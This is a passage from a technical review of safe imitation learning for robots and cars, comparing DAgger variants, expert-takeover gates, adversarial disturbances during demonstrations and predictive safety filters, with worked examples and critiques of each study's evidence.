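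Wang and Kantor tested the method on a simulated three-link arm that moves in a plane. Behavior cloning from 500 demonstrations succeeded in 68.0 percent of trials. HG-DAgger, in which the expert decides when to take over, reached 87.3 percent after five rounds, and adding the calibrated noise raised this to 89.3 percent. Averaged over all rounds, the noise improved success by 2.8 percentage points, about as much as the best fixed noise level they found by testing.

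The best noise level changed as the policy improved. Large noise worked best in the first round, but by the fifth round the largest setting gave 84.8 percent, worse than HG-DAgger without noise. Keeping the noise level fixed may therefore harm a policy that has become more accurate.

In the more realistic simulation of an arm in an engine room, calibrated noise raised the success rate from 57.4 to 68.8 percent in the first round and from 58.1 to 63.4 percent in the second. These figures come from only three training runs, with standard errors of four to six percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

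Despite the offline calibration, the method still runs the learner to collect the expert's interventions. The experiments did this in a simulator, with a planning algorithm as the expert. On a real robot, a partly trained policy would move the arm among the obstacles until the expert took over. The added noise makes each intervention more useful, so the experimenter may need fewer, but it doesn't make collecting them safe.

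### Pushing the expert toward danger

Random noise pushes a car toward a wall no more often than away from it, so the log may contain few recoveries from the most dangerous states. In *SAFE-GIL*, Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) instead choose disturbances that bring the machine closer to failure. They first use a model of the machine to calculate a safety value V(x) for every state x. V(x) measures how close the machine will come to failure under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. When V(x) is zero or less, a strong enough disturbance can cause a failure whatever the controller does.

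During each demonstration, the computer adds the disturbance that lowers V fastest. For a robot approaching an obstacle, this usually means turning it toward the obstacle. The computer picks a new maximum strength for the disturbance at random at every step. The log again stores the expert's intended actions.

In simulation, a wheeled robot learned from a predictive controller to drive between obstacles. The trained policy collided in 19 percent of runs when the disturbance could reach 20 percent of the robot's maximum turning rate, and in 7 percent of runs when it could reach 60 percent. Ordinary random noise and DART did not improve safety in this task. The safer policy followed a less efficient path, with a cost about 6 percent higher in runs without collisions.

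The researchers also trained a policy to steer a simulated aircraft along a runway from a camera on its wing. The aircraft left the runway in 66 percent of runs with the weakest disturbance they list, 63 percent with an intermediate one, and 11 percent with the strongest. A moderate disturbance may therefore provide almost no benefit.

The hardware test used a small Crazyflie quadrotor, which a person flew between cylinders with a game controller. Ciftci and colleagues tested each trained policy five times in each of four obstacle layouts, two of which did not appear in the demonstrations. The behavior-cloned policy collided in 11 of the 20 flights, and the SAFE-GIL policy in none. With so few flights, the true collision rate of the SAFE-GIL policy could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence, but the difference from behavior cloning is large.

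### Is disturbing the expert safer than running the learner?

A disturbed expert can also crash, and Ciftci and colleagues warn that strong disturbances can lead to states from which the expert can't recover. They found that disturbances of 20 to 30 percent of the control range best balanced safety and performance, and they suggest adding a safety filter during the demonstrations. They don't report how many collisions occurred during data collection, so their results compare the finished policies but not the dangers of the two training methods.

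The main advantage of a disturbance is that the experimenter can limit its size. Suppose that each push moves the car sideways by at most d, and that the expert's control leaves a fraction ρ of any offset after one step. Starting from the center, the offset can never exceed

d/(1 − ρ).

If each push is at most 5 centimeters and the expert halves the offset at every step, the car stays within 10 centimeters of the center. A learner that makes offsets grow has no such limit. But if the expert removes only 1 percent of the offset per step, the same pushes can move the car 5 meters from the center. A person who reacts half a second late may also let five pushes in the same direction move the car up to 25 centimeters before correcting.

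Adversarial pushes are more likely to reach this limit than random ones, which partly cancel out. Adversarial pushes may also be more dangerous than running a fairly good learner that rarely steers toward obstacles. An experimenter can reduce the danger by starting with very small pushes and increasing them as long as the expert still recovers easily. This doesn't help where a single small push can cause irreversible damage.

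### Practicing in a simulator

An experimenter can also run DAgger entirely in a simulator, where the learner's mistakes cause no real damage. An algorithmic expert can then use exact positions that the learner's camera doesn't provide, and can spend minutes on each label because the experimenter can pause the simulation. After the last round, the experimenter copies the learner to the real car.

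This removes distribution shift only to the extent that the simulator behaves like the car. Suppose a learner trained in the simulator applies u = −1.1x to the lane system. In the simulator, the offset becomes −0.2 times its previous value at each step and quickly disappears. On the real car, each command takes effect one step late, so

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) − 1.1·x(t−1).

The car now weaves from side to side, and the swings grow by about 5 percent per step, or roughly 11-fold in 50 steps. It soon reaches states that were rare or absent in the simulated rollouts. Any labels the simulated expert gave those states were correct for a car that responds at once, so more rounds of DAgger in the same simulator would not correct the mistake.

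A control delay caused a similar failure on the Crazyflie. Ciftci and colleagues gave the behavior-cloned policy an override that took control when a simplified model showed that a collision was near. The model assumed that the drone tilts immediately when commanded. With two rows of two cylinders, the drone still collided in 40 percent of flights, compared with 60 percent without the override. When the researchers simulated a flight without the delay, starting from the moment the override took control, the drone avoided the cylinders and completed the task. The override was not a policy trained by DAgger, but a learner that practiced in that simulation would not have encountered the delay until it flew the real drone.

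The same simplified model worked well enough for choosing the disturbances in SAFE-GIL, probably because it was used only to choose where to push, while the recorded recoveries came from the real drone and a real pilot. An inaccurate model can make the pushes less useful or more dangerous, but it doesn't put false physics into the training data. That is an advantage of collecting recoveries on the real machine, if the expert can keep it safe.

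### Learning from recordings of unwanted behavior

Companies and researchers may already have recordings of collisions, near misses or illegal driving. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses such recordings without running the learner or consulting an expert. It starts with a small set of runs that completed the task but broke safety limits, and a larger set that mixes safe and unsafe runs. Nobody has to mark when each run became unsafe.

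The computer draws a group of K run segments from the bad set and another from the mixed set. It trains a network to estimate a cost for each state and action, so that the bad group has a higher average cost than the mixed group. Larger groups make this comparison more reliable. If one run in ten in the mixed set is safe, a random group of 16 whole runs contains at least one safe run 81 percent of the time, and a group of 128 almost always does. Behavior cloning then copies the mixed set but gives far less weight to runs with a high estimated cost.

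In tests on six simulated tasks, SafeMIL learned from 50 bad runs and 200 mixed ones. On a walking robot with a speed limit, its safety cost was 1.2 above that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs, compared with 14.7 above for plain cloning and 6.9 above for the best competing method. By this measure, SafeMIL also did best on two other speed-limit tasks and one of three navigation tasks.

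The other navigation results were worse. In a task where a robot circles close to a boundary, SafeMIL's excess cost was 39.2, compared with 4.8 for the best alternative. In a button-pressing task, it was no safer than plain cloning. Burnwal and colleagues report a median 3.7-fold improvement over the best alternative across the six tasks, but the median doesn't reflect these failures. A developer can't assume that the method will help on a new task, and checking requires some measure of the true safety cost.

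Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, allow for recordings that range gradually from safe to unsafe. Their method also estimates the future cost of each action under the new policy, so the policy can avoid actions that look harmless now but usually lead to trouble later. It then imitates the recorded actions while keeping the expected total cost below a chosen limit, increasing a penalty when the policy exceeds it. They report a nearly 2.8-fold improvement over the best competing method across their speed-limit and navigation tasks.

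Neither method guarantees that a particular run will be safe. OSIL limits an average cost, and the network that estimates this cost is trained on the same recordings. If the policy drifts into a state that none of the recordings contain, the estimate may be wrong. A recording of a car sliding into a ditch can teach the learner to avoid the actions that came before the slide, but it doesn't show how a good driver would have regained control.

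## Can handing control back to the expert keep training safe?

A gate can keep training safe only if it detects danger early enough for the expert to prevent harm, and the expert is ready to take control. Most gates use a proxy for danger, such as disagreement between the learner and the expert. Researchers have rarely counted the failures that occur during training, so there is little evidence that these gates work.

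### Comparing the learner's action with the expert's

The simplest automatic gate lets the learner act only while its action â stays close to the expert's action a*:

‖â − a*‖² ≤ τ,

where τ is a fixed threshold.

If the expert's action is available at every step, the executed action never differs from it by more than √τ. The learner is then no more harmful than a disturbance of that size added to the expert's driving. By the earlier limit for a disturbed expert, the offset can't exceed √τ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the offset that remains after one step under the expert.

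In the lane example, the unstable clone's steering differs from the expert's by 0.6 times the offset. With τ = 0.0025, the two actions may differ by up to 0.05, so the clone keeps control until the offset passes about 0.083. Starting from an offset of 0.01, the clone drives for 23 decisions before the expert has to step in, and after that the expert makes about one decision in eight. The offset never exceeds 0.1, whereas it passed 1 at step 49 when the clone drove alone.

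Asking a human expert for an action at every step requires the expert to steer constantly. To avoid this, Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict from the camera image whether the learner's steering would differ too much from the expert's. Their method, SafeDAgger, gives the expert control whenever this network predicts a squared difference above 0.0025, which is a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. The rule does not account for differences in braking.

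Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a car-racing simulator with 40 other cars on each training track. On new tracks, the cloned policy drove perfectly when the classifier could hand control to the expert, who drove 7 percent of the time without traffic and 11 percent with it. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly alone. Zhang and Cho conclude that SafeDAgger lets a policy learn "without any catastrophic experience". But they measured laps and damage only in test drives, and don't report how many crashes happened during data collection. The test drives with the classifier are indirect evidence that data collection was safe, because it used the same kind of classifier to hand over control.

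The classifier can fail for the same reason as the learner. It is first trained on the expert's driving, so it has seen few of the states that only the learner reaches. If it wrongly marks one of these states as safe, the expert doesn't take over. SafeDAgger also collects expert labels only for states that the classifier marks as unsafe, so the new data contain nothing to correct the mistake.

Zhang and Cho expect the classifier to generalize better than the learner because its task is simpler. For example, it may only need to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one. In their sample images, it seemed to mark a scene as unsafe when other cars were present or a sharp curve was beginning. They saw a similar trend when they trained a version to predict disagreement a second in advance, which would give a human driver some time to respond.

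### Doubt as a substitute for danger

The same steering error can be harmless in the middle of a wide road and cause a crash beside a wall. A single threshold on disagreement is therefore too strict in some places and too loose in others, as Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, point out. Their learner consists of several networks trained for the same task. The average of the networks' outputs, ā, is the learner's action, and the variance of the outputs, σ², is its *doubt*. The learner acts only if both

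‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where χ is the limit on doubt.

The networks tend to agree in states that resemble their training data and disagree elsewhere. Experts usually avoid danger, so Menda and colleagues assume that unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous.

One test of handing control back used a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak for the expert, a mathematical controller, to bring it to rest from every state. A training run counted as a failure if the pendulum entered a state from which the expert could not recover. This is a good definition for judging a gate, the rule that decides when the expert takes over, because a handover after that point is useless.

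When the gate used only the doubt rule, with χ = 0.001, no run failed over six rounds and 30 repetitions. The disagreement rule alone led to failures at both thresholds tested. Runs failed less often with τ = 0.05 than with τ = 0.1, but the learner also learned less. Even the stricter threshold allowed a torque difference of 0.22, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the 180 runs under the doubt rule were independent, seeing no failures would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.7 percent.

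A map of the pendulum's states helps explain the difference. The disagreement rule gave the learner control in scattered, often dangerous states where its output matched the expert's by chance. The doubt rule kept the learner close to states the expert had already labeled.

Menda and colleagues also used HalfCheetah, the simulated running task. They had no definition of failure for this task, so they measured the score the expert and learner earned together during training. For the same loss in joint score, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the disagreement rule. Using both rules together protected the joint score even more.

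*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017), an earlier method by the same group, estimates the learner's uncertainty with a single network. It runs the network many times with random parts switched off and lets the learner act if enough of the resulting actions are close to the expert's. On HalfCheetah, this rule kept the joint reward as high as when the expert acted alone, while the disagreement rule did not.

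### Familiar states can still be dangerous

Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Suppose five networks have all learned the unstable clone's steering rule. At an offset of 1 they output 0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21, while the expert would steer −0.40. The variance is 0.00004, far below the limit in the pendulum experiment, so the doubt rule would leave the learner in control. EnsembleDAgger's disagreement rule would catch the error, because the squared difference between the mean output and the expert's action is 0.36, but it can do so only if the expert's action is available at that moment.

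A state can also be both familiar and dangerous. If a task requires the expert to pass close to a hazard, the recordings contain many examples of this, and the networks may agree closely there. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes familiar states are safe, and that this assumption fails in such cases. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, give the example of a robot moving a fork close to a person's mouth. The robot may have seen this many times, but a small error there matters far more than the same error in free space.

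Doubt can still carry information about risk, as Kelly and colleagues found when they used human interventions to choose a doubt threshold.

### A person who decides when to take over

In Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the learner drives until the human expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and keeps full control until choosing to return it. Only the expert's actions during these takeovers go into the training data. Having full control spares the expert the lag that drivers feel when the car randomly follows either their commands or the learner's.

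The task was to weave between cars parked in randomly chosen lanes of a two-lane, one-way road. The policy received the car's position, heading and speed, along with its distances to the lane edges and the nearest obstacles, and it controlled steering and speed. Behavior cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger each started with 10,000 labels and added 2,000 per round. The last HG-DAgger round added fewer because the learner could by then avoid dangerous situations without help.

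In simulation, Kelly and colleagues tested every policy on the same eight obstacle layouts. HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other two methods.

They then repeated the comparison on the full-size car described earlier, with a safety driver on board and the road and obstacles simulated. The expert watched the simulated scene and used a second steering wheel and set of pedals. Turning the wheel took control from the learner, and pressing a button gave it back.

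In the first 5,000 test samples, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the HG-DAgger policy had none. The reported rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove about one kilometer. A policy that averages one collision per kilometer would complete a kilometer without one about 37 percent of the time, so the difference in collisions could easily be chance. The cloned policy's six road departures are harder to explain by chance. Kelly and colleagues warn that they have too little data from the car for firm conclusions, and treat the results as a reason for further tests.

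These figures describe the trained policies. The paper doesn't report how many times the car left the simulated road or hit a simulated obstacle during training, or how many times the safety driver had to step in. The experiment is therefore evidence that HG-DAgger trains a better driver, but it doesn't show how safe the training was.

### A doubt threshold learned from human takeovers

Kelly and colleagues also recorded the learner's doubt each time the expert took over. They set a threshold at the average doubt over the last quarter of these takeovers, because the later policies were most like the finished one.

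To test the threshold, they started the finished policy in simulated states on either side of it. From low-doubt states, it collided once and left the road once per 1,650 meters. From high-doubt states, it collided every 133 meters and left the road every 83 meters, so doubt clearly separated safer states from riskier ones on this task.

Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy and proposed an automatic gate as future work. Such a gate would probably react more slowly than the expert it replaced. The threshold is an average of the doubt recorded when the expert took over, so some takeovers happened at lower doubt, and in those cases the gate would have reacted later or not at all. The threshold also includes some human delay, because the expert had to notice the problem and turn the wheel before the computer logged the doubt. Finally, the threshold needs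 careful tuning. When Kelly and colleagues raised it by a fairly small factor, the resulting map marked dangerous parts of the road as safe.

### Noticing in time

Kelly and colleagues concede that HG-DAgger is unsuitable when the expert can't quickly recognize and respond to danger. How quickly the expert must respond depends on how fast errors grow. The unstable clone's offset grows by 10 percent per decision. At ten decisions per second, it grows 2.6-fold during the second that a supervisor might need to react. The supervisor must therefore start responding by the time the offset reaches 38 percent of the maximum the road allows, when the driving may still look normal. If the offset doubled at every decision, no human supervisor could respond in time.

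Watching several robots makes the delay longer. Suppose a supervisor looks at three robots in turn, for one second each. A problem can go unseen for two seconds, and the supervisor needs another second to react. Over those three seconds, the clone's offset grows 17-fold.

Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robot arms, each of which had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. In the HG-DAgger condition, participants watched all three arms and decided when to take over. In the other conditions, the robots requested help, and participants played a card-matching memory game between requests.

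The three arms together completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session with HG-DAgger and 9.2 with ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues' own method, even though participants using ThriftyDAgger were also playing the game. Participants reported more frustration and mental load with HG-DAgger, which Hoque and colleagues suggest came from watching several robots at once.

The action counts show how divided the participants' attention was. In the HG-DAgger condition, they were steering one arm in 198 of the 350 time steps, or 57 percent, while the other two kept moving. The study measured completed tasks and workload rather than reaction times, so it doesn't show how late people took over. Also, a missed problem in this simulation led only to a failed attempt.

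Robots that request help don't need to be watched constantly, but they may have to wait for an answer. On average, each robot arm stood idle for 7 percent of the session with ThriftyDAgger and 11 percent with SafeDAgger. Waiting is safe for an arm holding a ring, but a car in traffic or a drone in flight needs something else to keep it safe until the supervisor is free.

### Fewer and longer handovers

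With a single threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps. In the lane example, the expert takes over roughly every 0.8 seconds, for one decision at a time. LazyDAgger, an earlier method by Hoque and colleagues, uses two thresholds. The expert takes over when the predicted disagreement rises above the higher threshold and keeps control until the disagreement falls below the lower one.

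Suppose the expert in the lane example still takes over at a disagreement of 0.05, but returns control only when the disagreement falls below 0.005. Each takeover then lasts four decisions, and the clone drives for the next 29. The expert still does about 12 percent of the driving, but takes over only every 3.3 seconds. A person could not take over for a tenth of a second every 0.8 seconds, but might manage this slower rate.

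*TubeDAgger* (2025) keeps the two thresholds but replaces disagreement with distance from the expert's usual path. Before training, it uses expert rollouts to calculate a tube, made up of one region for each time step that should contain the states the expert reaches. The expert takes over when the learner gets too far from the center of the tube and returns control once the learner is well inside it again. In four simulated tasks, the learner needed fewer handovers than with LazyDAgger before it could do the task alone. The paper's two sets of handover counts differ widely, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

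The tube shows where the expert tends to go, not where the expert can recover. On a wide road, for example, a car can leave the tube harmlessly. In the experiments, the target confidence that the tube contained the expert's states was only 80 percent. The method also requires an estimate of how far into the task the learner is. If a car has waited at a red light for longer than the expert did, the software has to correct for the delay, or it will compare the car's position with the wrong part of the tube.

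### A budget of requests

ThriftyDAgger estimates risk in addition to the usual measure of uncertainty. A network Q̂ estimates the probability that the learner will reach the goal from its current state, discounted so that slower success gives a lower value. The risk is 1 − Q̂. The robot requests help if either uncertainty or risk exceeds its threshold. The person then keeps control until the learner's action is close to the person's own and the risk is low.

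Supervisors choose how often they are willing to take over. If they choose 1 percent, the method sets each threshold so that 1 percent of the states visited so far exceed it. This is convenient, but it makes the number of requests depend on the supervisor's availability as well as on the danger. Choosing a lower percentage raises both thresholds, even if the learner has not improved.

In the ring task, Hoque and colleagues trained each method from 30 demonstrations and then tested the learner without expert help. The ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 each for SafeDAgger and behavior cloning. Removing either ThriftyDAgger's doubt measure or its risk estimate reduced its successes to 49, so both contributed.

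They also tested the finished policies with the gate switched on and a person ready to help. ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts. SafeDAgger failed in 3 and LazyDAgger in 9, although the person could have helped if the gate had handed over control in time. This is some of the clearest evidence that gates based on predicted disagreement can miss trouble, though the trouble here was only an unfinished task.

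On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and HG-DAgger in 10. With help, both succeeded every time.

The risk estimate has two drawbacks for safety during training. It treats every failure alike, so an arm that gets stuck counts the same as one that breaks something. It also needs data from the learner, so the cloned policy first runs on the robot before the gate has any thresholds. On a dangerous machine, those runs would need some other protection.

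### When the handover itself causes a crash

A sudden change of command can destabilize a robot that is already moving. In his work on CubeDAgger, Kobayashi encountered this problem on a real four-legged robot. A person watched through the robot's camera and steered its body to scoop up three balls with a net. Kobayashi first used EnsembleDAgger as the gate that decided whether the operator or the learner had control. Early in training, the learner stayed in control and made wrong movements. To regain control, the operator had to exaggerate commands until they differed from the learner's by more than the gate's threshold. The robot then switched abruptly to these exaggerated commands and ran into walls before the operator could correct them.

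The problem came from combining a disagreement rule with a human expert. An algorithmic expert outputs the same action whether or not it has control, but a person whose commands have no effect will push harder. These exaggerated commands may also have spoiled the training data, because the method records them as labels.

CubeDAgger replaces the switch with a weighted combination of the expert's action and those of the learner's networks at each step. The expert gets more weight as the disagreement grows, so the command changes gradually. Kobayashi safely completed three trials of 30 one-minute episodes this way, but stopped the EnsembleDAgger condition after one trial because of the strain on the operator. That one trial is too few to estimate how often such collisions happen, but it shows that a gate designed for safety can cause them.

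A compromise between two actions can be dangerous too, because if one passes an obstacle on the left and the other passes it on the right, an action between them may lead straight into it. CubeDAgger also requires the expert to supply a command at every step, so the expert isn't free to do anything else.

### Safe timing and useful timing

An early handover is usually safer, but it may teach the learner less. In simulation, Kobayashi compared two settings of EnsembleDAgger across three tasks. The looser gate produced policies that coped better with disturbances, but the joint score fell sharply during data collection, whereas the stricter gate kept it close to the expert's. CubeDAgger produced policies at least as robust as those from the looser gate, with a much smaller loss of score during training.

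In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how the timing of the expert's takeover affects the retrained policy. They used vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a simulated drawer-opening task, they moved an object into an unfamiliar pose and had the expert take over at one of six fixed times. Every version trained on the same number of expert actions. The retrained policy succeeded in 42 percent of tests when the expert took over immediately and 78 percent when the expert waited until step 80. In the early takeovers, much of the expert's effort went into movements that the robot could already make.

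The TimelyDAgger gate monitors signals inside the network and hands over control when they no longer resemble those from successful demonstrations. It adjusts its threshold after each takeover. If the expert first has to undo the robot's last movement, the takeover came late, so the threshold drops. If the learner would have done much the same as the expert, the threshold rises. This works when a late takeover wastes only a few movements, but not when it means a broken arm, because the threshold drops only after the damage is done.

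The method gave the highest success after retraining in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model. Its scores for detecting failures ranged from 61 to 100 percent, where 100 percent means catching every failure without a false alarm, so a developer can't assume that the gate will work equally well on a new task. Zhao and colleagues also assumed that their simulated expert could finish the task from any state in which it took over. Their simulated "human-gated" baseline was a rule that handed over control after a predefined failure, so its weaker results are weak evidence of how well an attentive person would do.

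### What researchers measured during training

Most of these experiments measured how well the finished policy performed, the number of handovers or the joint reward of the expert and the learner. Few counted the failures that occurred during data collection.

| Method | Evidence about safety during data collection |
|---|---|
| SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho | No count of crashes; damage measured in separate test drives |
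| DropoutDAgger, Menda and colleagues | Joint reward of expert and learner |
| EnsembleDAgger, Menda and colleagues | Pendulum: no failures with the doubt rule alone, some with the disagreement rule alone. HalfCheetah: joint score only |
| HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues | No count of incidents; collisions and road departures measured for trained policies |
| ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues | Main results give interventions and actions per episode, not damage |
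| *TubeDAgger* | Joint reward in one navigation example; number of handovers in the other tasks |
| CubeDAgger, Kobayashi | Joint score in simulation; on the real robot, wall collisions in the EnsembleDAgger trial and safe completion of all CubeDAgger episodes |
| TimelyDAgger, Zhao and colleagues | No count of harm; failure detection measured on separate runs without an expert |

Joint reward is a weak measure of safety because, like the imitation gap, it is an average and can hide rare disasters.

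The pendulum experiment is the only one in the table that counted failures systematically. Its expert was an algorithm that computed an action at every step and could take over without delay. The same gate would have been less protective if the expert had been a human supervisor or a predictive controller that needs a second to plan.

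## Can a safety filter protect the system while the learner practices?

A safety filter can keep a partly trained policy within set limits during training if it has a good enough model of the machine, can measure how close the machine is to those limits, and can find a safe alternative in time. It checks each of the learner's actions before it reaches the motors and replaces any that it can't certify as safe. The filter uses its model to predict whether an action would break the limits, unlike gates based on learned uncertainty, which react to unfamiliar states. It also doesn't need an expert who is ready to take over.

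### How the filter checks an action

A car can still be inside its lane when it is already certain to leave it, for instance because it is going too fast for the next bend. The filter therefore has to look further ahead than the next state. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a *predictive safety filter* that searches at every step for a backup trajectory, a short plan that ends where the machine can stay safe indefinitely. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, built one for a miniature race car. If the learner proposes the action u_L, the filter looks for a plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} that minimizes

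‖u_L − u₀‖²

subject to these conditions:

- x₀ is the car's current state.
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), where f is the model that predicts the next state.
- Every xᵢ is a permitted state, such as a position on the track, and every uᵢ is an action the car can carry out.
- The last state, x_N, lies in the terminal set S.

The car executes u₀, and the filter solves the problem again at the next step. If a safe plan can begin with the learner's action, the filter leaves that action unchanged, so u₀ = u_L.

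The terminal set S must be *invariant*, which means that all its states are permitted and some fixed control rule κ keeps the car inside it. For every x in S, the car can carry out the action κ(x), and the next state f(x, κ(x)) is also in S. For a car on an empty test track, the states in which it stands still form an invariant set under the rule "keep the brakes on".

Invariance ensures that once the filter has found a safe plan, it will have one at every later step. Suppose the plan passes through x₁, x₂ and so on to x_N, and the car executes the first action, u₀. If the model is right, the car is now at x₁. The remaining actions, u₁ to u_{N−1}, still lead safely to x_N, and the action κ(x_N) then keeps the car in S for one more step. Together these form a new safe plan of N actions, and the same argument applies at the next step.

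The choice of the terminal set S affects how much freedom the learner has. A car that can brake at 8 meters per second squared needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 meters per second. If the filter plans only 1.5 seconds ahead and every plan must end at a standstill, it can't let the car go faster than 12 meters per second, even on an empty straight. A longer plan would allow more speed but take more computing time. A larger terminal set, such as one that includes steady driving along the middle of the track, can also allow more speed.

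### DAgger on a miniature race car

Tearle and colleagues used this larger kind of terminal set for a 1:28-scale radio-controlled car on a track 80 centimeters wide. Their set contains states close to steady driving along the center line, and a simple steering and throttle rule returns the car to the center from any of them. They ran an optimizer from a thousand random starting points to look for a state in the set from which the rule would take the car out of it, and found none. This is good evidence that the rule keeps the car in the set, but it doesn't prove it.

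A motion-capture system tracked the car, and a laptop ran the filter 80 times per second, planning 60 steps ahead, or three quarters of a second. In one test, a person using a joystick deliberately missed corners and swerved toward the wall, but the filter kept the car on the track.

In the DAgger experiment, the expert was a predictive controller that covers as much track as possible while staying within the boundaries. A network trained on its demonstrations then drove the real car through the filter, and the expert labeled the visited states afterwards. Because the filter protected the car, the expert didn't have to compute labels in time to prevent a crash and could plan further ahead than it could while driving.

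In the first episode, the network's actions would have cut corners, and the filter corrected them at several places on the track. By the fourth or fifth episode (the paper gives both numbers), the car followed a line closer to the expert's, with almost no large corrections. Tearle and colleagues show the corrections as colors along the car's path but don't count them. They also didn't run DAgger without the filter, so the experiment doesn't show how many crashes the filter prevented.

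The guarantee was not strict on the real car either. The researchers let plans exceed the track limits or miss the terminal set, at a high penalty, so that the solver would always return an answer. The terminal set is also invariant only where the track's curvature is constant, which excludes the points where a straight meets a bend. They report that the car handled these transitions in practice.

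### When the model is wrong

Suppose the filter is designed for a car that can brake at 8 meters per second squared, but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 6. At 20 meters per second, the filter lets the learner drive to within 25 meters of an obstacle before the filter applies the brakes. The car now needs 33 meters to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 10 meters per second. The Crazyflie override described earlier failed in a similar way, because its model left out the drone's control delay.

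A filter can allow for errors in its model by leaving a margin that grows along the plan. In the earlier lane example, the offset shrinks by 10 percent per step without steering. If an unknown push can add up to 0.05 at each step, the prediction may be off by 0.05 after one step, 0.095 after two and almost 0.5 after many. With the line at an offset of 1, a long plan would have to end within 0.5 of the center, so the margin takes up half the lane. Wabersich and Zeilinger calculate such margins from a statistical model, and their filter keeps the machine within its limits at all times with a chosen probability.

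Even a small deviation can put the machine in a state for which the filter has no plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimization problem that steers the machine back toward states where the original filter works. This problem always has a solution because it allows temporary violations of the safety constraints. The method helps when a robot has slightly crossed a safety margin, but not after a collision.

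In *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots*, Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues (2022) tested a filter with a deliberately simplified model on a simulated robot arm with two flexible links. The arm had to move its tip to a target near a wall or the ground without touching either. The expert was a predictive controller too slow for real-time use. They trained one network to copy it with DAgger, starting with 100 demonstrations and collecting 500 more during training. They trained another by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

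The expert was the most accurate and violated the fewest constraints. The DAgger policy came second on both counts, and the reinforcement-learning policy did worst. Adding a filter to the finished policies greatly reduced violations but made the policies slower to compute and less accurate. With the filter, the DAgger policy was nearly as safe as the expert and needed about an eighth of the expert's computing time.

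Mamedov and colleagues also made the simulated material 10 percent less stiff without adjusting the controllers to match. The expert remained accurate. Both learned policies got worse without the filter, especially at respecting the constraints, but their performance changed little when the filter was on. The filter already used a coarser model than the simulation and had safety margins, which probably helped it tolerate the change.

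The paper says the network and filter together guarantee that the safety constraints are met. However, the reinforcement-learning policy still violated some constraints with the filter on, and a filter with a true guarantee would prevent violations with any policy. The study also doesn't show how well a filter protects the system during training, because DAgger collected its data in simulation without one.

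### Filtering a policy trained offline

A behavior-cloned policy also needs protection when it first controls the robot alone. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter to policies that learned only from recordings and plan several actions at a time. The filter calculates the whole volume the robot would sweep through during the next actions. It accepts them only if this volume touches no obstacle and a stopping maneuver is available at the end. Otherwise, the robot follows the last backup plan that passed the check.

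The filter prevented every collision in the simulations, but its effect on task performance varied. In a maze, the cloned policy always reached the goal but did so safely in only 15 percent of runs, partly because its training data included collisions with the walls. With the filter, it reached the goal safely in 97 percent of runs. The backup planner alone did so in 58 percent, because it could avoid walls but not plan a long route.

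In a harder task, an arm had to pick a can out of clutter and put it in a bin. The filter raised the rate of safe successes from 58 to 68 percent for one type of policy and lowered it from 62 to 58 percent for another. Across policies with different settings, the change ranged from a gain of 16 percentage points to a loss of 18. Some policies had succeeded by pushing other objects out of the way, which the filter blocked. The first type of policy also took almost twice as long with the filter, because it kept generating movements that the filter blocked.

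A filter's corrections can also take a policy into states that its training data don't cover. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated arm and an object moving around its table. Without a filter, the cloned policy completed an average of 91 percent of its tasks, but unsafely. A filter that changed the arm's direction to avoid the object reduced this to 4 percent. With a filter that kept the arm on its planned path and only slowed or stopped it, the policy completed 69 percent, or 72 percent when the filter allowed gentle contact. The policy's observations didn't include the arm's speed, so slowing down didn't make them unfamiliar.

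### How filtering changes the learner's data

In DAgger, a safety filter determines which mistakes the learner can make and therefore which states the expert labels. The unstable clone from the earlier example steers u = +0.2x when its offset is x. If the filter's only limit is an offset of 1, a clone that starts at 0.01 drifts outward for 48 decisions. The filter does not intervene during this time because zero steering would still bring the car back. After that, it reduces each steering command just enough to hold the car at the limit, where the clone proposes +0.2, the filter allows +0.1, and the expert would have steered −0.4.

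The car stays within its limits, and the expert's labels for the outward drift show the learner how to correct its mistake. But in a one-minute rollout of 600 decisions, 551 of the recorded states are identical, with the car on the line. An experimenter could need fewer labels by ending the rollout or returning the car to the center after a few corrections in a row.

As in ordinary DAgger, the log must store the expert's action. If it stored the filter's +0.1 instead, the learner would copy a controller that steers toward the line whenever it can do so without crossing.

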